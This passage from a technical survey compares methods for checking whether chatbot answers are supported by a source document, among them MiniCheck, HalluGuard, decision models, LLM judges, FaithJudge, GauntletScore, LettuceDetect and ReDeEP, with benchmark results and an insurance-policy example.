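| QAFactEval | 1.4 billion | not given | $1.87 | 66.5% |
| SummaC, maximum rule | 60 million | 371,000 | $0.85 | 67.9% |
| SummaC-Conv | 60 million | 381,000 | $0.85 | 62.1% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4.7 million | $0.20 | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 770 million | 35,000 | $0.24 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | not given | not given | $107 | 75.3% |

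These results are from 2024, and both kinds of checker have improved since. The results show how much the choice of training data matters. MiniCheck beat AlignScore with less than a hundredth of the examples, though its model was also twice as large. SummaC-Conv, the better SummaC version on its own summarisation benchmark, did worse here than simply taking the maximum.

Two features of the recipe could cause trouble with contracts. To get more examples, the first procedure recombines the facts of a claim in every possible subset and labels each new claim as supported by the full document. If the splitter has separated a right from its condition, as can happen with the burst-pipe answers, one subset will state the right without the condition and still be labeled "supported". How often this happened depends on how many of the original claims were conditional.

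The other feature is that a synthetic document fails to support a claim because information is missing. Neither procedure is designed to produce a document that grants a right in one sentence and withdraws it in another. When a claim comes with several documents, MiniCheck accepts it if any one of them supports it, which is SummaC's maximum rule on a larger scale.

MiniCheck also gives no reason for its verdict. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a checker with 4 billion parameters that writes a justification citing the document. They had a large model rewrite 86,024 web pages in 18 styles so that the checker would also learn from texts such as reports and dialogues. The same model wrote one claim for each page. Half of the claims were supported by the page, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter made statements not found in it.

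A large and a very small model then judged every claim and explained their verdicts. Training pushed HalluGuard towards the large model's response and away from the small one's, using only the 75,360 pairs where the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models both preferred its response. This raised balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact from 73.8% to 75.7%. Among the benchmark's datasets, it added 11 points on claims from Wikipedia but only 0.3 on answers based on retrieved text, and it lowered accuracy by almost 4 points on one set of news summaries. HalluGuard's justifications may be worth more to many operators than the extra accuracy, because a person can look up the cited passage.

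### Decision models

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI. Like the other decision models of 2026, Jev doesn't generate text. It takes some material and a list of questions about it, and returns a probability for every possible answer. Each question can ask for a yes or no, one of several options, or a level on a scale, and a single call can include dozens of questions. An insurer could send the clause and the chatbot's answer with two questions, one asking whether the answer contains unsupported statements and the other offering the options "supported", "contradicted" and "not found". The second question would recover the three-way verdict that MiniCheck gives up.

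In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general language model. One of their tests used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, which includes question answering, summaries and descriptions of data. Annotators had found unsupported or contradictory content in 943 of the responses.

| Checker | Flawed responses missed | Sound responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test |
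|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |

The three have nearly the same balanced accuracy but make different kinds of errors. Perplexity Decider missed about 297 flawed responses and raised about 55 false alarms, while gpt-6-sol missed about 56 and raised about 499. The other three decision models had clearly lower balanced accuracy, at 64% to 76%. RAGTruth's annotators marked content that was in the response, so a checker probably gets little credit in this test for noticing that a response omits an exclusion stated in the source.

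The probabilities are the main selling point, but they are only partly reliable. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Liu and colleagues found the decision models overconfident, though less so than the GPT-6 models. Guo and colleagues tested Jev on 44 benchmarks for ten kinds of AI failure, including six for unsupported claims. Jev generally gave bad responses a higher probability of being bad than good ones, with a median AUROC of 0.886, but its average probability often differed from the share of responses that were bad. A threshold of 0.5 could therefore flag far too few responses or too many. Guo and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with ten labelled examples from the intended use. Wording the question more precisely improved AUROC by only 0.006.

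### Long documents and scattered evidence

Every entailment model has a limit on how much text it can compare reliably. Faujdar and Kadvani measured the effect of this limit on HaluEval's summaries, whose source documents have a median length of 3,458 characters. Their entailment model reached an AUROC of 0.567 when given only the first 800 characters of the document, and 0.629 when given 1,600. With 3,200 characters, AUROC fell to 0.577 because the text was longer than the model was built to handle. Splitting the document into chunks and applying SummaC's maximum and mean raised AUROC to 0.683 but required about twenty times as many comparisons.

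Chunking therefore helps a great deal when the alternative is to ignore most of the document, but it also brings back the maximum rule, which misses exclusions. In *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023) argue for making a single comparison with the whole source and subtracting the model's contradiction probability from its entailment probability. Most checkers use only the entailment probability. In their data, many faithful texts had entailment scores near zero, but the model had classed almost all of these as neutral. Nearly everything it classed as contradicted was unfaithful.

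They also averaged 15 runs of the model, each with a different random part switched off, to steady the score. In addition, they added phrases that make no checkable claim to the training examples without changing the labels. Ordinary entailment models tended to reject a reply such as "I love American pancakes, they are like Scotch pancakes", because no document can confirm what the speaker loves. They could also reject a reply in which an insurer's chatbot says it is sorry to hear about the pipe.

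All three changes together raised average AUROC from 0.798 to 0.832 on nine datasets of summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. An entailment model over 30 times larger, with 11 billion parameters, reached 0.815. Most of the gain was in dialogue, and the larger model still usually scored higher on summaries. Because the single comparison includes the whole source, an exclusion can at least lower the score, but a long policy would still have to fit within the model's input limit.

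Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, studied documents well beyond that limit, including judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that average 386 sentences. For each sentence of a human-written summary, they gave the checker the most similar sentences from the judgment. AlignScore's average score was 0.36 with those sentences alone and 0.64 when it also received the two sentences on each side of them. SummaC's average rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. The average for a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60, and was 0.84 in a separate test that gave it the full document.

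People wrote these summaries, so most of the low scores are probably false alarms, and more context seems to reduce them. But the test included no summaries known to be wrong, so it can't show whether more context made the checkers more accurate or just more lenient. Sentences in the legal summaries also scored lower when they resembled more parts of the judgment. Such sentences tend to condense many passages into a general statement that no single passage supports. "Your policy covers most kinds of water damage" would be a similar case.

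### Scores that move for the wrong reasons

A good checker should give the same score to two wordings of the same claim. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways that were supposed to keep it accurate, then scored the old and new versions. These are some of the average scores for 351 summaries of human rights judgments:

| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Reworded with negations |
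|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Paraphrasing alone lowers AlignScore's scores on legal text from just above the usual threshold of 0.5 to well below it. Its scores were more stable on summaries of science fiction stories and computer science papers, so its results on news or fiction may be a poor guide to how it performs on legal text. Paraphrasing hardly changes MiniCheck's scores.

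MiniCheck's sharp drop in scores on negated rewrites is weak evidence of a flaw, because some of those rewrites may have changed the meaning. They were meant to be logically equivalent to the originals, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". When Mujahid and colleagues ran an entailment model over the rewritten legal summaries, it marked 56% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradicting the original, compared with 3% or less for every other kind of rewrite. They reply that a negation can look contradictory in one sentence and still preserve the meaning of the whole. But in an example they print, an original that describes solvers learning from observations becomes a statement that they do *not* learn from observations, and a checker should lower its score for that change.

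Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested sensitivity to meaning better by comparing harmless edits with real corrections. They used summaries that annotators had marked as wrong and then minimally corrected. A checker's score should rise for the corrected version and barely change for a paraphrase. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv scores did not rise meaningfully for the corrections. For most of the trained checkers, adding an unrelated sentence copied from the source raised the score about as much as fixing the error, or more, even though the error remained.

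Adding text with no factual content, such as "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, also raised scores from SummaC-Conv, AlignScore and MiniCheck. The average increase was 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a real correction produced. In an example chosen to be striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the threshold for acceptance. Chatbots often write similar phrases, such as "according to your policy". Removing them before the check, as some claim splitters do, seems an easy precaution.

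In a last experiment in the same paper, Ramprasad and Wallace tested how well surface features alone could predict the human labels. They trained a simple classifier on features such as word overlap and called an example hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six checkers they tested, including one based on GPT-4o mini, did worse on the hard examples than on the easy ones, and the performance of QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply. An answer that copies a clause almost word for word but leaves out its exclusion would probably be hard, because its surface features suggest that it is supported.

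## Language models as judges of support

An LLM judge is a general language model that checks answers by following written instructions. It needs no training for the task, and an operator can change what it counts as an error by rewriting a sentence in the instructions. But small changes in wording can alter its verdicts in ways the operator didn't intend.

### What the judge reads and returns

To compare gpt-6-sol with decision models, Liu and colleagues gave it the source document, the user's request and the chatbot's answer. The prompt defined an error as a substantive claim that contradicts the document or adds something the document can't reasonably support, "even if the introduced information might be true in the real world". It also listed what to accept, including fair paraphrases, reasonable inferences, harmless introductory phrases and refusals to answer.

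That list included answers that only leave out details. The rule makes sense for news summaries, which always leave something out, but a judge that followed it literally would accept the burst-pipe answer that omits the exclusion.

gpt-6-sol returned a verdict and its own estimate of the probability, without an explanation. The estimate was a poor warning of mistakes. Across the five kinds of error in the study, only one of which concerns a source document, the model was at least 90% confident in 88% of its verdicts, and 69% of its mistakes were among them.

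*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models keep to a supplied document. One of its prompts tells the judge model to label each sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no evidence (a greeting, for example). The judge gives a short reason for every label, and a quotation from the document for "supported" and "contradictory". A program can confirm with a text search that the quotation is in the document, but not that it supports the sentence, so a person may still have to compare the two.

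### How the prompt changes the verdict

Jacovi and colleagues tested seven prompts with three models on about 400 answers that people had labelled. The table shows four of the prompts. The first number in each cell is the share of flawed answers that the judge missed, and the second is the share of sound answers that it flagged.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
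| One verdict on the whole answer | 94% / 1% | 95% / 4% | 73% / 7% |
| Sentence by sentence, with quotations | 53% / 12% | 69% / 4% | 47% / 31% |
| The same, with stricter rules | 32% / 17% | 56% / 5% | 34% / 35% |
| Stricter rules and a double-check | 18% / 39% | 37% / 21% | 26% / 49% |

When asked for a single overall verdict, GPT-4o accepted nearly every flawed answer. Under the stricter rules, a quotation must fully establish the sentence, doubtful cases count as unsupported, and the judge may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". These rules alone cut GPT-4o's miss rate from 53% to 32%. Each prompt changes several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much the quotations contribute. All the figures for missed errors are rough because the test set had only about 60 flawed answers.

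Newer models are also sensitive to the prompt's wording. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested a slightly modified prompt on 320 labelled answers. The reported precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught 19 of the 68 flawed answers with the old prompt and 46 with the new one, while its false alarms rose from 18 to 69 out of 252 sound answers. Changing the prompt can therefore make a judge much stricter without making it much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

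Asking for a list of errors instead of one verdict also makes judges more thorough. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,405 short news summaries in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. Other annotators had already explained the summaries' errors, and the researchers rewrote each explanation as a list of separate errors. GPT-4o then suggested further errors, which the researchers checked by hand. This raised the total from 1,627 to 2,131 errors and revealed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that the earlier annotators had passed.

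Four large models from 2024 then described every error they could find. GPT-4o matched their descriptions with the researchers' list of errors, and its matches agreed closely with people's. With plain instructions, the models' average F1 was 0.46. Adding three worked examples raised it to 0.54, and asking the models to reason step by step, without examples, raised it to 0.60. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning had the best single result, 0.67.

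Worked examples affected models differently. GPT-4o found 56% of the errors with them and 35% without. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 39% with them and 49% without, though a larger share of the errors it reported were real. The examples seem to change both how readily a model reports an error and how well it recognises one.

The models caught more flawed summaries when they had to list every error than when they gave a yes-or-no verdict, but they also raised more false alarms. A similar trade-off appeared when the researchers gave GPT-4o only flawed summaries and told it that they contained errors. The share of errors it found rose from 51% to 55%, but the share of its reported errors that were real fell from 77% to 70%.

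### FaithJudge and labelled answers to the same document

Most worked examples come from other documents. FaithJudge, introduced by Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, uses examples about the document under review. It works in three steps:

1. Several language models answer the same request from the same document, and people mark the unsupported words in each answer, note the relevant passage and label the kind of error.
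2. When a new model answers that request, the judge receives the document, the earlier answers with their labels, and the new answer.
3. The judge decides whether the new answer is consistent with the document.

Suppose annotators have already marked "30 days" as unsupported in another chatbot's answer about the burst-pipe clause and noted that the clause gives 14. A judge that reads this note first should easily catch the same mistake in a new answer. It should also check the deadline more carefully, even if the new answer gets it wrong in a different way.

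The main test used FaithBench, which has ten summaries for each of 75 articles. The benchmark uses articles on which earlier checkers often disagreed, so the summaries are unusually hard to judge. For each summary, FaithJudge's prompt included the other nine summaries of the same article with their labels. The table compares FaithJudge with the strict sentence-by-sentence prompt from FACTS Grounding, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge in both cases.

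| Test | Balanced accuracy, plain prompt | Balanced accuracy, FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth question answering | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth descriptions of data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

The FaithBench row leaves out summaries whose only errors were harmless or debatable. Counting those as errors lowers both figures, to 65.2% and 77.6%. With more labelled answers, the judge caught more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. The gain also depended on the judge model. Among the small models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) rose from 52.6% to 71.9% on FaithBench, while Llama 3.1 (8 billion) stayed at about 61%.

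The method suits its original purpose of ranking many language models on a fixed set of documents. A chatbot that summarises the day's news never has labelled answers to work with, but an insurer might, because it gives the same policy to thousands of customers who ask similar questions. In these tests, though, the labelled answers always responded to the same request as the new answer, so the gain may not carry over to a question about a different clause.

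### True claims that are not in the document

LLM judges often accept a claim that is true but absent from the document. Peisakhovsky and colleagues give the example of an article about a Japanese spacecraft that landed on an asteroid. A summary correctly calls the asteroid Ryugu, but the article never names it, so the judge should flag the claim as unfaithful.

For each of four models, Peisakhovsky and colleagues took 150 errors that the model had missed and sorted them by type. True additions were the most common type for all four. For GPT-4o, 102 of the 150 were true additions and 17 were false additions. The rest were mostly facts that the summary altered or wrongly combined.

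Two further tests suggest that outside knowledge caused these misses. In the first, annotators turned each addition into a question and answer, and the researchers measured the probability GPT-4o gave to the answer being correct. For most of the true additions, it was close to 1. In the second, annotators replaced the true detail with a similar but false one, such as another British city in place of London. GPT-4o caught 88.1% of these errors, although it had missed all the originals. Because a judge's verdicts can vary between attempts, chance could explain part of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

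The second test also suggests that checks on artificial errors can overstate an LLM judge's accuracy. A dataset made by inserting false statements contains the additions that judges catch easily but few of those they miss.

Labelled examples reduce the problem but don't remove it. FaithBench's annotators used a separate label, "benign", for summaries whose additions were true but not in the article. FaithJudge accepted 60% of these summaries (50 of 84), compared with 19% of those with clearly unwanted errors. When Tamber and colleagues added "benign" as a third verdict, FaithJudge chose it for only 10 of the 84. Human annotators also disagreed more about these cases, so some of the labels may be wrong.

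A language model checking a chatbot's answer against an insurance policy may miss unsupported claims that match common industry practice. For example, many insurers require an approved plumber or pay for a hotel during repairs, so the model may accept either claim even if the policy doesn't mention it.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) treats this as a case of knowledge conflict, in which the information in a model's prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Researchers had studied such conflicts in models that answer questions, but not systematically in judges that grade answers against a supplied reference.

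Better prompts may help. Peisakhovsky and colleagues defined an error as anything the text can't verify, but they didn't state in their prompts that a true addition still counts as one. Liu and colleagues did, and with their prompt gpt-6-sol missed only 5.9% of the flawed RAGTruth responses. That figure covers every kind of error in the dataset, not just true additions. On the 77 responses in which annotators had marked only subtle errors, gpt-6-sol missed 22%. Requiring a supporting quotation should also help, because no passage in the article names Ryugu.

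### Judges that favour their own model family

A chatbot and its judge may be the same model, or come from the same company. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. Part of such a gap can reflect real quality, because a model that writes better answers should also rate them higher. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews earlier work that found this confusion between bias and quality. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other companies.

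*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) separates bias from quality in medical question answering by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges must have been responding mostly to the answers themselves.

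However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards models from their own family. Neither study measures whether a document supports a claim, and ranking medical answers depends more on taste than checking a deadline against a clause in the source.

Tamber and colleagues came closer to that task by having three models judge o3-mini's answers to the same 511 requests. o3-mini flagged 64 of its own answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94. Gemini flagged slightly more of its own answers, 31. Differences in general strictness were far larger than any sign of favouritism. Choosing a judge from another company is still a sensible precaution, since a judge from the chatbot's own family has probably learned many of the same facts and mistakes.

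### Combining several models

FACTS Grounding uses several judges to reduce this bias. The first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The benchmark has 1,719 requests in fields such as finance, medicine and law, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each judge accepted an answer only if the document supported every claim that needed support. The score was the share of answers each judge accepted, averaged across the judges.

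A vague answer could pass this test without being useful. "Your policy covers some water damage in some circumstances" may be fully supported, but a customer can't tell from it whether a burst pipe is covered. The judges therefore also check whether an answer addresses the request, and answers that fail this check count as inaccurate. In the first version, this step lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

The second version, which Cheng and colleagues described in December 2025, keeps the same requests but uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On the 320 labelled answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the sound answers and caught 49% of the flawed ones. GPT-5 accepted 73% and caught 68%.

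The highest score that Cheng and colleagues report is 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the judges were equally strict on the full benchmark, a model whose answers were all sound would score only about 78%, so this score doesn't mean that a quarter of Gemini's answers were unfaithful. The results also don't settle whether the judges are biased toward their makers' models. Google and OpenAI, which made the two judges, also made the four highest-scoring models, but OpenAI made the two lowest-scoring ones as well.

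Combining judges doesn't always improve accuracy. Tamber and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models raised balanced accuracy on RAGTruth summaries from 84.9% with o3-mini alone to 88.0%, but lowered it on question answering from 85.4% to 83.8%. They kept a single judge to save money.

GauntletScore, from November 2026, combines three models in a more elaborate way. Hobbs and Hinson call them "readers". Two are inexpensive decision models and the third is a general frontier model. The program breaks a claim into parts and gives the readers a question about each part, with a fixed set of answers. For the 30-day answer, one question might be whether the clause gives a reporting deadline of 30 days. The program stores each answer with the reader that gave it and the passage behind it, so a reviewer can trace a verdict to its evidence.

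A fixed rule based on Bayes' theorem then combines the answers. It starts from even odds that the claim is supported and multiplies them by a ratio for each answer:

odds = 1 × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the probability of that answer if the claim is supported, divided by its probability if the claim is not supported. In an invented example, ratios of 4 and 3 give odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of 92%. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds. The program limits the size of each ratio so that one very confident answer can't decide the verdict, and it counts evidence from the same origin only once.

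The system counts a contradiction only if two readers agree on it. It uses the third reader unless the first two are both confident that the document supports the claim, and it settles any remaining disagreement by a weighted vote. Hobbs and Hinson compared the full system with each reader on 2,992 claims from LLM-AggreFact.

| Checker | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported claims missed | Balanced accuracy |
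|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 17.5% | 22.5% | 80.0% |
| Frontier model alone | 20.3% | 20.5% | 79.6% |
| First decision model alone | 10.5% | 32.2% | 78.7% |
| Second decision model alone | 11.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |

GauntletScore raised fewer false alarms than the frontier model alone but missed more errors. Both differences are statistically significant, but the difference in balanced accuracy is not. Hobbs and Hinson attribute the pattern to the two-reader rule, which makes the system less likely to reject a claim. They value this because reviewers learn to ignore a checker that often raises false alarms. The trade could be a bad one for an insurer, since one missed exclusion may cost a customer far more than an unnecessary review costs the company.

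The program also has a simple rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. Wrong numbers are among the errors that matter most in a policy, but on the full test of 29,320 claims, the rule rejected 107 supported claims and only 29 unsupported ones.

Hobbs and Hinson are founders and shareholders of Genstrata, which sells GauntletScore, so they were testing their own company's product. As precautions, they froze the system before the test, ran every claim once and published all the verdicts. Outsiders can therefore check the score, but they can't repeat the experiment because the prompts, the rules and the names of the readers remain secret. The frontier model also had only one attempt, with one instruction that Hobbs and Hinson wrote. A different instruction might have reversed the result, since a prompt can greatly change a judge's errors.

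### What a judge costs

In Liu and colleagues' test on RAGTruth, gpt-6-sol took two seconds and cost about 0.4 cents per response, or about $41 a day for a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers daily. Long documents cost more to check. At the study's price of $2 per million input tokens, reading a 20,000-token policy costs 4 cents, so checking twelve claims separately would cost 48 cents per answer if the operator paid for the whole policy each time. FaithJudge adds to the cost by including its labelled answers in every prompt, and a panel multiplies the cost by the number of judges.

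GauntletScore saved little because it still used the frontier model for about four in five claims. For the other fifth, the two decision models were confident that the document supported the claim, and the verdict was right 98.7% of the time.

Liu and colleagues found a cheaper method that uses no general language model. Perplexity Decider judges every response and passes the 20% it is least confident about to Jev. On RAGTruth, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for gpt-6-sol, and cost just over 1% as much. They had chosen the 20% share on the same data. When they chose the share on separate data, balanced accuracy was 84.2%, and the lead over gpt-6-sol could have been due to chance. The method is still much cheaper, but mistakes that Perplexity Decider makes with confidence are not passed to Jev for checking.

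## Marking the unsupported words and reading the model's internal signals

Most of the checkers described so far label a claim or a whole answer as supported or unsupported, and someone then has to find the unsupported words. A span detector marks those words directly. In the 30-day answer, it should mark "30 days" where the answer gives the reporting deadline, but not where it describes the empty home.

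### How people marked the errors in RAGTruth

Training a span detector requires answers in which people have marked the errors. Most of the work below trains on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which includes 989 everyday questions with web passages, 943 news articles to summarise, and 1,033 restaurants and bars to describe from structured data and reviews. Six language models from 2023 responded to each request, giving 17,790 responses.

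Two annotators independently marked the unsupported words in each response, and a third review followed if their markings differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of marked passages. Their labels separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident errors from subtle ones. For example, according to one source, 3D ultrasounds are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A response gave 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. They also marked additions that might be true, and tagged them so that other researchers can exclude them.

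The annotators found errors in 68.6% of the business descriptions but only 29.1% of the answers to questions.

### Labelling every word of an answer

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) trained a span detector on these markings. The detector reads the document, the question and the answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It marks every token above 0.5 and joins neighbouring marked tokens into spans. If "within" scored 0.2, "30" 0.9, "days" 0.7 and "and" 0.1, it would mark "30 days". The larger version has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. It needs only the text, so it works with any chatbot.

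On RAGTruth, LettuceDetect reached an F1 of 79.2% for flagging flawed responses but only 58.9% for marking the right characters. It found 54% of the unsupported text (35% in news summaries), and 65% of the text it marked was unsupported. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4 Turbo to mark the errors, it had an F1 of 28.3% across the three tasks.

In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) extended the test to computer code, the output of developers' tools and structured documents. They began with correct answers and had a language model propose small replacements, such as a different version number. A program made each replacement and recorded exactly which characters had changed. This produced 74,285 new examples, half of them with errors. They trained a 2-billion-parameter detector on these examples and older datasets, including RAGTruth, and compared its F1 scores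 with those of gpt-oss-120b, a general language model.

| Source material | New detector, flagging answers | New detector, marking words | gpt-oss-120b, marking words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Tool output | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Research papers | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Software guides | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Wikipedia | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RAGTruth | 0.82 | 0.57 | not tested |

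The original LettuceDetect scored only 0.17 for marking words in code. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck caught every flawed code answer, but only half of its flags were correct. Since about half of the answers were flawed, it must have flagged nearly every answer. Kovács and colleagues found that most of these checkers treated correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the source, when they should have checked whether it followed from the request.

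Documents in ordinary prose are more like an insurance policy, but the high scores on them are probably too optimistic. The new detector did worst on RAGTruth, the only set in the table with errors that language models made on their own and people marked by hand. An inserted error has an exact beginning and end, and a detector can learn what such insertions look like.

### Why scores for marked words are hard to read

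Annotators often disagree about where an error begins and ends. One might mark "30" in the 30-day answer, while another marks "within 30 days". If a detector marks "30" and the reference annotation is "within 30 days", it has found 2 of 14 characters. Its F1 is 0.25 when calculated on characters and zero when the boundaries must match exactly.

Belikova and Rykov measured this effect on 154 English examples from Mu-SHROOM, a dataset of language models' answers to general questions in which several people marked each answer. They treated each annotator's markings in turn as a detector's output and scored them against the other annotators' markings. The reference was either the characters that most of the others had marked or all those that any of them had marked.

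| Metric | What earns credit | Against the majority | Against all markings combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Character F1 | Shared characters | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Character IoU | Shared characters as a fraction of all characters marked by either side | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| DetEval-1D | Enough overlap, including at least 80% of the reference | 0.57 | 0.24 |
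| Span Coverage F1 | A marking that lies entirely inside the reference | 0.41 | 0.75 |

Scores for the same human markings range from 0.07 to 0.75. Even against the majority's markings, an annotator reaches a character F1 of only 0.65. LettuceDetect's 0.59 on RAGTruth may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, though the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison.

Belikova and Rykov proposed Span Coverage F1 because annotators often choose a shorter or longer version of the same phrase. In 22% of the pairs of differing annotations, one set of markings lay inside the other. But marking a single character in each reference span earns a perfect score while covering only 3% of the text the annotators marked.

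How much the boundaries matter depends on how the marks are used. Marking "30" or "within 30 days" is equally useful to a person reviewing the flagged sentence, but if software deletes the marked words, marking only "30" leaves "within days".

### Comparing a sentence's probability with and without the document

A language model can also check an answer without giving a verdict. Given a finished sentence, it can calculate how probable each word was. If the sentence relies on the document, its words should become less probable when the document is removed. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, averages this difference over the n tokens of a sentence:

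gap = (1/n) × Σₜ [ log p(wₜ | document, earlier words) − log p(wₜ | earlier words) ]

A low gap suggests that the sentence is unsupported. In an invented example, the word "14" in the reporting deadline has a probability of 0.80 with the burst-pipe clause and 0.05 without it, so it contributes log 16, or about 2.8. The word "hotel" in the hotel answer might have a probability of 0.02 either way and contribute nothing.

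Earlier researchers used this comparison to score whole answers. Bouke applied it to single sentences and tested it against other checkers on three datasets. The figures are AUROC scores for ranking unsupported sentences. One 14-billion-parameter model calculated the probabilities, and another of the same size was the judge.

| Checker | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short-answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|
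| Probability gap | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The model that calculates the probabilities doesn't have to be the one that wrote the answer, so an operator can check a closed commercial chatbot with a small open model. The version of the gap that needed the least computing used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It still scored 0.717 on RAGTruth, with about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and needed less than twice as much computing as this version. The gap's main advantage is that it needs no training.

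Removing one part of the document at a time also shows which part the sentence depends on most. Three annotators reviewed 120 supported sentences and found that the identified part fully or partly supported 82.5% of them.

The gap works badly when the model could have produced the sentence from memory. Bouke attributes the low scores on short-answer questions to this. Insurance policies might cause the same problem. A correct statement of a very common condition would be fairly probable even without the policy, so it could trigger a false alarm.

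FRANQ uses similar probabilities to estimate whether a claim is true, not whether the document supports it. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine two cases:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + (1 − P(supported)) × P(true if unsupported)

For long answers, FRANQ uses AlignScore to estimate the chance that a claim is supported. It then uses the answering model's probability for the claim as an estimate of the chance that the claim is true, calculating that probability with the documents for the supported case and without them for the unsupported case. FRANQ therefore needs the answering model's word probabilities, and its main version also needs some labelled claims to put the scores on a common scale.

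On 76 questions that called for long answers, a version of FRANQ was the best method at ranking false claims for each of the four small models tested. That makes it useful for general questions but unsuitable for checking answers about a policy, where general knowledge doesn't count as support.

### Reading attention and hidden states

Some detectors use signals from inside the answering model as it writes. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses signals from attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads bring information from earlier text, including the document, into the calculation of the next word, while feed-forward layers add knowledge stored during training.

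For each token of the answer, ReDeEP finds the 10% of document tokens that an attention head weights most heavily, and measures how similar their internal representations are to the new token's. This is the context score, E. It also measures how much each feed-forward layer changes the model's probabilities for the next word, which is the knowledge score, P. The final score adds these up over selected layers and heads:

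score = α × ΣP − β × ΣE

The weights α and β are positive, so a high score means the model relied heavily on stored knowledge and little on the document. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.733 on RAGTruth when it scored single tokens and 0.746 when it scored longer chunks.

However, much of that result may come from telling business descriptions apart from other answers. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flagged every business description and accepted everything else. It scored 0.712 regardless of what the answers said, because 86% of Llama 2's business descriptions contained errors. Within each task, the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and a worse-than-guessing 0.395 on business descriptions.

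The same shortcut can't explain Bouke's results. A version of that method with additional features, including sentence length, scored between 0.736 and 0.800 within each of the three tasks.

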